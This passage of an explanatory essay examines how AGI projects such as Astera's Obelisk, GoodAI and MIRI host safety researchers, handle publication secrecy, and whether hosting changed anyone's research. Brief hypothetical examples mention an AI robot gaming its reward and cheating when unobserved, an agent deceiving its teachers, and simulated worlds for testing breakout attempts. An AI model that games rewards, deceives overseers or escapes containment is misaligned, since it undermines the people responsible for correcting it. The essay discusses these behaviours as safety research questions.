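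The reply supports studying compassion and guilt more than studying the Steering Subsystem as a whole. It suggests a more precise publication rule, under which researchers could share findings about social drives freely but would think carefully before publishing new details about how the brain controls attention or sets up its learning networks. Byrnes has not formally adopted this rule, and applying it would still require judgement because one circuit may do several jobs.

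Byrnes's argument also conflicts with McCaleb's. McCaleb does not want to withhold what Doris Tsao's and George's teams discover about how the brain perceives and learns. By Byrnes's reasoning, these are among the insights most worth delaying until people understand human drives better.

### MIRI's secrecy by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies AI alignment, restricted publication much more than any of these projects. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, explained a new policy of "nondisclosed-by-default research". According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), most results would stay inside MIRI "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release results because it expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI's *2018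 in review* (2019) confirms that the policy covered its research overall, not just a few sensitive projects.

When nobody is sure whether a result is safe to publish, the default determines what happens. If a researcher found a new way for an AI to divide a long task into steps, and colleagues disagreed about whether it was dangerous, MIRI would keep the result private until somebody made a case for releasing it. An organisation that favours openness would probably publish it unless somebody made a case against doing so. The researcher usually wants to publish, so stopping publication there would require a busy colleague to object to a friend's paper.

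Secrecy by default also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't correct mistakes in research they haven't seen, and Bostrom warns that groupthink may affect safety work especially badly. He allows an exception for a group that is unusually altruistic and focused on safety. Outsiders might care less about safety than the group's members do, so involving them could make its work worse. MIRI could plausibly have claimed this exception, but so could almost any group that considers itself unusually altruistic and focused on safety.

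Bostrom also notes that secrecy can make hiring harder, because researchers like to build a reputation. MIRI was still optimistic about recruitment six months after announcing its policy and most likely expected six to eight hires by the end of 2019. This is weak evidence that secrecy did no harm, since MIRI might have attracted more people without it.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's decision was useful because the field could learn from its consequences. OpenAI had written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future, which is close to Bostrom's idea of starting open and closing later. But a secret programme is a poor experiment because outsiders can't compare what MIRI withheld with what would have happened if it had published everything.

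By 2024 MIRI had turned towards policy and public outreach, according to readers' comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. One supporter agreed that technical alignment was very unlikely to keep up with the pace of AI. It is unclear whether MIRI ever formally ended its 2018 policy, but secrecy is less useful for its newer work in any case, because it has to publish its arguments to persuade governments and the public.

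### Which rules could anyone enforce?

A rule about publishing is enforceable if someone can tell when a person has broken it and can do something about it. The statements by GoodAI, Astera, Byrnes and MIRI differ a good deal on both points:

| Statement | Date | Who decides | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodAI will publish race entries under an open licence | November 2017 | GoodAI | Yes, for any entry actually released under such a licence |
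| Safety advice should be free and anonymous | November 2017 | Nobody named | No, it was only a proposal |
| Astera will weigh safety in deciding what to release | May 2025 and July 2026 | Nobody named | No |
| Astera's award winners need an acceptable publication plan | 2026 | Moss and Chou | Yes, Astera can refuse the award |
| Byrnes considers whether an idea is better kept private | Undated | Byrnes | No |
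| MIRI keeps most results private by default | November 2018 | MIRI, by explicit decision | Within MIRI |

GoodAI's and Astera's enforceable rules all encourage publication, while their commitments to caution depend on goodwill. This is partly because outsiders can easily check whether something was published but can rarely see a decision to withhold it. MIRI's policy was the only clear rule for withholding results, since an employee who published without permission would have broken it, but outsiders could not check how MIRI applied it.

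Astera could make its own promise enforceable without adopting MIRI's default. It could name a reviewer who does not work for George, require that person's written approval before his team releases any code, and publish the approval criteria. Byrnes would be an obvious person to consult because he has thought about which parts of neuroscience are safest to share. But he depends on Astera for his job, so the reviewer should probably come from outside Astera.

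## Did hosting change the research on either side?

An organisation can pay for AGI research and safety research without either affecting the other, just as a university can employ a chemist and a historian who never speak. Hosting changes the research only if somebody makes a decision that would probably have gone differently without it. Several kinds of evidence could show this, though each may have a duller explanation:

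| Evidence | Example for the cleaning robot | Duller explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The lab drops or delays a project | Its builders shelve a version that can change its own goals | They ran out of money or interest |
| The lab changes a reward | The robot no longer earns points for a dirt-free camera view | An engineer saw it staring at the wall and fixed a bug |
| The lab withholds a result | It keeps back the code that makes the robot learn faster | The code was unfinished |
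| Builders and safety researchers publish together | They test whether the robot cheats when nobody is watching | One side contributed little more than its name |
| A safety researcher takes a question from the lab's work | Will a robot that never stops learning keep its values? | Everyone in the field is asking the same thing |

A dropped project, a new reward or a withheld result would show that safety research had affected the lab. A safety research question taken from the lab's work would show that the lab had affected the safety research, and a joint paper could show influence in either direction.

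Shared opinions are weaker evidence of influence, because institutes tend to hire people who already agree with them. Byrnes published the first version of his series, including both of his plans for aligning a brain-like AGI, before Astera hired him in August 2022. Astera therefore did not give him his main ideas, though it may have affected his later work.

### Byrnes and Obelisk

Byrnes has worked from Boston, across the country from the lab. In *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview that seems to date from early 2025, he called his work at Astera "mostly independent reading and research". He did not think anyone else was systematically working out how the brain produces human social instincts. He was evidently not relying on help from Obelisk's researchers, several of whom were interested in neuroscience at about that time.

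His annual reviews give the same impression. In the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research* and again a year later, he expected to influence AGI developers through published research, whereas someone in regular contact with an AGI lab could influence them more directly. He thanked McCaleb and Astera for their support in both years, but he did not name Obelisk in either set of acknowledgements, and the 2024 review never mentions it.

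Acknowledgements leave a lot out, and Byrnes may have talked to Obelisk's staff privately. But he records who changes his mind. In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he credits his coworker Seth Herd with catching the mistake that made him rewrite his posts on social drives. He also says that a reader, Sharmake Farah, led him directly to *Reward Button Alignment* by patiently questioning him in comment threads. He would probably have given similar credit to an Obelisk researcher who had done as much.

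Herd's correction is the clearest sign that working at Astera changed Byrnes's research. But the correction came from another alignment researcher, and Farah's example suggests that a good critic does not have to work for the same employer.

Byrnes also had reasons to keep his distance from people building AGI. He told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that he would much prefer AGI to arrive later. If capabilities researchers are going about it the wrong way, he said, "then great", and he does not want to correct them. He declined to explain on air why he expects LLMs to stall, saying there is no point in spreading his reasons if they are wrong, and that they could help somebody build AGI if they are right.

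Byrnes was not talking about Obelisk in particular, but the same reasoning would apply to it. If he had looked at Fluid, Obelisk's 2024 prototype, and seen why it was failing to learn, he would have had a reason to withhold the explanation that an ordinary colleague would give.

He also doubted that he had much to offer builders yet. He hoped the many people already working on brain-like AGI would eventually adopt a good technical plan for making it safe, but he was not keen to approach them before he had one.

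Alignment research can offer useful advice before it has a finished plan. For example, Kevin McKee was giving agents at Obelisk a novelty reward. Byrnes thinks curiosity becomes dangerous in a powerful AGI, which should never have to choose between people's welfare and its own curiosity. Obelisk could have tested a change clearly connected to his work by reducing the novelty reward as an agent became more capable and measuring how much less the agent learned.

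Byrnes wants developers to have secure simulated worlds, checked by security experts, for testing whether an AI tries to break out. He also wants these worlds to be easy to use, because otherwise busy developers will not bother with them. Obelisk had engineers who were already building simulated worlds, but the two sides do not seem to have published a joint project on this or anything else. McCaleb, who was paying Byrnes, and three Obelisk researchers co-wrote the lab's paper on agents that rehearse before acting, but Byrnes was not a co-author.

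Byrnes worked on one problem that Obelisk shared. In 2025 he studied what happens to an AI's desires when it never stops learning, and Obelisk wanted to build agents that never stop learning. But he traces the question to his own plan for controlled AGI, so he would have needed to answer it even without Obelisk.

### A second alignment researcher

Seth Herd spent about 16 years after his doctorate modelling how networks in the brain produce memory, planning and decisions. He now works on alignment full time as a research fellow at Astera. Unlike Byrnes, he expects the first AGI to come from LLMs, probably after developers add memory for past events and better control over goals. He wants to find ways of aligning such systems that a company in a hurry would use, and he expects companies to keep training AIs to follow instructions.

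In June 2026 Herd's index gained a series of posts on continual learning, with titles such as "How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?" His own earlier forecast explains the series at least as well as Astera's influence does. In April 2025 he had argued that LLMs would acquire memory and that this would change how people have to align them. The topic does overlap with the work of Astera's AGI team, which has had continuous adaptation on its list since at least 2024. But the series is about LLM agents, and the team is looking for alternatives to the way companies build LLMs.

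Herd describes himself as one of the "outside researchers" whose work could help AGI developers get alignment right. He evidently has the big LLM companies in mind, but the phrase also suggests that he does not feel like an insider at Astera, his employer, which is itself trying to build an AGI. He also writes that if it were up to him, he would shut down all AGI development.

### A lab mistaken for a safety group

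At least one guide to AI safety did not distinguish Byrnes's work from Obelisk's. *What is Obelisk's research agenda?* appears to be a development copy of an entry in AISafety.info, a reference site that answers questions about AI risk. In October 2024, the entry described Obelisk as "a research lab focused on brainlike AGI safety" that was also developing brain-like AGI. It said the lab was studying how people form goals and considering two routes to alignment, "Controlled AGI" and "Social-instinct AGI".

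Those are Byrnes's two plans, under the names he had used since 2022. The entry also attributes to Obelisk Byrnes's main worry, a misaligned agent that learns from reward and has a model of the world.

Astera described Obelisk quite differently. In May 2025 it said the lab was "engineering AGI", and none of the lab's three research problems was about alignment. Under a separate heading on safety, Astera promised to assess risks but did not describe any alignment research. It did want its AGI to be safe, so the guide was right that the lab cared about safety but wrong about the lab's day-to-day work.

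Nothing suggests that Astera encouraged the mistake. The writer probably knew that Byrnes worked at Astera, saw that Astera had a brain-inspired lab, and assumed they were connected. But the error could have done harm, because the entry ended with the skills readers would need to help. A neuroscientist who wanted to make AI safer might have applied to Obelisk and spent the next few years making agents explore and plan better.

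### What Astera did with Byrnes's conclusions

By 2026 Byrnes had been at Astera for more than three years, long enough for his conclusions to affect its plans. He had concluded that scientists should understand the brain's inborn drives before they understand how the cortex learns, but Astera has been moving in the other direction. Astera's *Neuro-AI*, as it stood in July 2026, lists six research problems where Obelisk had three, and none of the six is about what goals an AI should have. The additions are reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different, building layered models of the world, and finding out what AI engineers can learn from the structure of the neocortex.

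In February 2026 McCaleb also suggested that biological principles could lead to AI "more naturally aligned" with how people think, a view Byrnes had already disputed. Byrnes had told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that alignment was "much harder" for brain-like AGI than for LLMs, because LLMs imitate people automatically. He pointed out that people who learn by pursuing reward imitate others only when they want to. A teenager might take up skateboarding because someone he admires does it, and give it up if someone he despises starts.

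Dileep George and Byrnes also disagree about how transparent brain-inspired AI will be. George hopes it will be easier to interpret, while Byrnes expects only a slight improvement. In a brain-like AGI, people could see that the part that evaluates thoughts had just rejected one, but they still wouldn't know what the thought was.

McCaleb's disagreement with Byrnes, whose research he funds, suggests that Byrnes's conclusions have not shaped what Astera tells the public. Astera's safety page of July 2026 featured Simplex and did not mention Byrnes. McCaleb may still have good reasons for his optimism.

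McCaleb planned for Astera's neuroscience and AI research to influence each other. George is supposed to work closely with Doris Tsao. Her discoveries about the brain would guide his engineering, and his engineering problems would give her new questions to study. The announcement describes no similar arrangement between George and the alignment researchers.

Byrnes had argued with George about AGI safety before George joined Astera. The 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research* lists a July post called "Response to Dileep George: AGI safety warrants planning ahead", which appeared 19 months before McCaleb announced George's appointment. They may well have continued the argument as colleagues. If Byrnes has persuaded George, a safety question should eventually appear among the AGI team's problems. None had by July 2026, but George had been in the job for only five months.

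Tsao's group could provide another sign. Byrnes has proposed an experiment to test his theory of laughter, in which a small group of cells in the hypothalamus should fire when the body is excited and calm at once. It would go roughly like this:

1. Start with the brainstem cells that researchers have already found to trigger the movements of laughter.
2. Use a tracer that travels backwards along nerve fibres to find which cells send signals to them.
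3. Look among those cells for a group in the hypothalamus that receives both kinds of input.
4. Stimulate that group, or examine its connections, to see whether it does what the theory predicts.

Byrnes believes rodents have the same circuit, and Tsao's team already works with mice. If her team ran this experiment, that would be good evidence of Byrnes's influence, because a team studying how the brain builds a picture of the world has no obvious reason to study laughter.

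### GoodAI's two roadmaps

GoodAI had a better chance of mixing the two kinds of work, since its safety team worked alongside its engineers. In August 2016, though, the company split its planning into two separate roadmaps. According to Rosa, the School group worked on the research roadmap, while the AI Safety team wrote the futuristic one.

The AI Roadmap Institute might have brought the two sides together. Rosa wanted it to describe research roadmaps and safety roadmaps in the same terms so readers could compare them. Someone could then have marked the point on the research roadmap where an agent would become capable enough to deceive its teachers, and asked which safety work had to be finished by then. GoodAI's published roadmaps of the AI race covered companies and governments instead, and did not link any danger to a particular skill on GoodAI's own list.

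The technical plans also show little change. Rosa put off goal alignment in 2015, and the Badger researchers still left safety off their list of remaining tasks in 2019, after GoodAI had employed a safety team for at least three years. The team may have given unpublished advice, but GoodAI does not seem to have reported dropping a project, changing a reward or holding back a result because of the team's findings.

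One small change fits the conclusions of the race workshops. GoodAI's 2016 mission was to develop general AI "as fast as possible", an aim that its own workshop report later linked to races. In the biography now on his blog, Rosa says he founded GoodAI "to develop AGI, to help humanity and understand the universe", which keeps the rest of the old mission statement but omits the part about speed. The workshops may have prompted the change, but Rosa may simply have shortened the sentence, and by then GoodAI was working mostly on games and drones.

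There is better evidence that the technical research influenced the safety research than the reverse. GoodAI began its research roadmap "almost as a side project" and soon found it so useful that it wanted an institute for comparing roadmaps. When its staff turned to the politics of the AI race, they used the same method, drawing branching paths from the present to several possible futures. They brought a planning method to the safety work, but no knowledge of how growing networks or Badger agents might go wrong.

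Even GoodAI's choice to study the AI race may owe little to its AGI work. In the preface to their collection *Artificial Superintelligence*, Yampolskiy and Duettmann (2020) write that the whole AI safety community had been paying more attention to coordination between developers. One reason they gave was that cooperation could let developers slow down when safety work needed more time. GoodAI took up the subject early, but others were turning to it too.

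### One person on both sides

Hiroshi Yamakawa of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI) promotes brain-based AGI and also writes about safety. WBAI's developers begin with a reference map of the brain's regions and how information passes between them. They decide what job each region does, write a program for that job, and connect the programs in the same pattern as the regions. For example, a group building a robot's sense of place would write a program to match the hippocampus. Another group could work on vision separately, because the map shows what information the two programs have to exchange.

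Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum inferred that WBAI follows the map because it expects a human-like AGI to be safer. If so, safety has influenced the project's most basic decision, which neither GoodAI nor Astera can clearly claim. But the brain also works, which gives WBAI an ordinary engineering reason to copy it. Telling the two reasons apart would require knowing what WBAI would do if a brain-like design turned out to be effective but dangerous.

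The order in which a team builds the parts of its system would be another clue to whether it is copying the brain for safety's sake. If Byrnes is right that kindness depends on inborn drives, a team motivated by safety would try to get the hypothalamus right early, while a team that put intelligence first could leave it until later or replace it with a simple reward.

Yamakawa's 2019 paper, "Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society", appeared in the special issue that Yampolskiy and Duettmann edited, as did the article by GoodAI's prizewinners Turchin and Denkenberger. Yamakawa's paper shows that someone promoting AGI was also writing on safety. But peace among AI systems can be studied without a map of the brain, since conventional AIs could come into conflict as easily as brain-like ones. Yamakawa has since worked on alignment in Japan.

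Influence is especially hard to detect when the same person does both kinds of research. Yamakawa can change his own mind without writing a memo or publishing a joint paper, so a lack of documents would be weaker evidence against influence in his case than in Astera's.

### Why host safety research at all?

Money is the simplest reason. Herd writes that alignment is badly underfunded compared with capabilities research, and AGI developers are among the few organisations with money to spare. Astera has paid Byrnes since August 2022. A one-year grant might have run out before he could sketch an answer to how human social instincts work, a question that had stumped him since 2019. He spent most of 2024 following leads, many of them dead ends, and published the sketch that November.

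This is a good argument for patient funding, but the funding doesn't have to come from an AGI project. Byrnes wrote the first version of his series on grants from people who were not building an AGI.

Safety researchers inside a lab can see what it is building, which is a better reason to put them there. In May 2026 the researcher Daniel Tan argued that AI labs probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they can never publish because it is too close to their capabilities secrets. If he is right, people outside the labs are missing some of the most useful knowledge in the field and may be underestimating how much hosted researchers have achieved.

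His argument is about companies that train advanced LLMs, so it applies less clearly to Obelisk, which had no product and published little. It also has the awkward consequence that alignment science kept inside one lab helps only that lab, while a careless competitor goes on without it. Outsiders also cannot check whether the lab has any such research.

Being close to a lab could also make safety research less speculative. Interviewees for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR AI, often named relying too much on theoretical arguments as one of the AI safety movement's mistakes. Byrnes's alignment proposals are largely theoretical, and he could have tested some of them on Obelisk's agents. Tests on small agents would not settle how an AGI would behave, but they might expose a bad idea with little effort.

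Hosting might also provide an early warning. Astera promised in 2025 to "continually measure and assess the risks of harm" as its research progressed. On Byrnes's view, such a warning could matter more for brain-like AGI than for any other kind. He told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that such an AGI might need only one or two consumer graphics chips. Governments can look for enormous data centres but cannot watch every computer that powerful, so people inside the project might be the only ones who notice the danger in time.

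That works only if someone on the project understands the danger and has someone to tell. Byrnes understands it better than most, but he is in Boston doing independent reading. Astera did not say in its 2025 and 2026 safety statements who would receive a warning or who could stop the work.

### What hosting can cost

Safety researchers may give the builders ideas for making AI more capable. Herd says he has grown more reluctant to publish his full theories of the brain in case they speed up AI development. According to the title of an article he posted in February 2026, human-like skills for monitoring one's own thinking would "aid alignment and capabilities" in LLMs. An AI that notices its own mistakes is easier to correct and does its job better.

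The usual reply is that researchers can choose subjects carefully, as Byrnes does when he studies the brain's social drives instead of its learning algorithm, but conversation is harder to control than publication. If Byrnes worked next to George, he might give away something useful over lunch without noticing. His distance from the lab protects against this, but also makes him less likely to change anything there. The benefits of hosting depend on the same contact that creates the risk, so an organisation cannot eliminate the risk without losing some of the benefits.

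Another drawback is that hosting safety researchers can make an AGI project look more responsible than it is. Some interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the safety movement had been wrong to support the leading AGI companies, because this led to a race. There was no consensus on this, and Astera is not one of those companies. But the mistaken guide to Obelisk shows how hosting could mislead people on a small scale. One researcher's agenda gave the whole lab a reputation as a safety group, apparently without anyone intending it.

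Other interviewees thought that spreading "a safety mindset" among AI researchers was one of the best ways to prevent disaster, and that is easier for someone who works with them. Byrnes has also criticized an approach to AGI in blunter words than an employee worried about embarrassing his institute would have chosen. In July 2026 he published an article called "RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI", where RL is reinforcement learning and search means looking through possible plans for a good one. The same month, Astera's AGI team listed learning from rare rewards and higher-level planning among its main problems. Byrnes was writing about the approach in general, and his title did not name Astera.

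The freedom to criticize a host institute is valuable, but it does not prove that the criticism has any influence. An institute can tolerate a critic for years, and even take credit for employing one, without changing its plans.

The last drawback is dependence on one donor. Byrnes once joked to an audience that they need not worry, because he was funded by "an entirely different crypto billionaire". He was presumably alluding to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, along with a fund that had promised grants to AI safety researchers. Money from McCaleb, Byrnes's funder, may be much safer, but McCaleb also runs the AGI programme that the safety researchers he funds might criticise. In February 2026 he signed his announcement as chief executive of "Neuro & AGI".

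A donor can also lose interest before he runs out of money. Rosa promised in 2016 to keep at least $10 million in reserve for GoodAI. The company survived, but it moved on to games and drones.

Herd gives a more general reason to want some safety researchers who do not depend on developers. He thinks alignment is probably possible, but too hard for developers to get right on their own "despite all of their biases and incentives". One objection is that he and Byrnes are on a developer's payroll and still say what they think, but so far they have done so while Astera's AGI research has remained far from anything dangerous. The arrangement will face a harder test if George's team builds something that works and Herd or Byrnes asks McCaleb to stop it.
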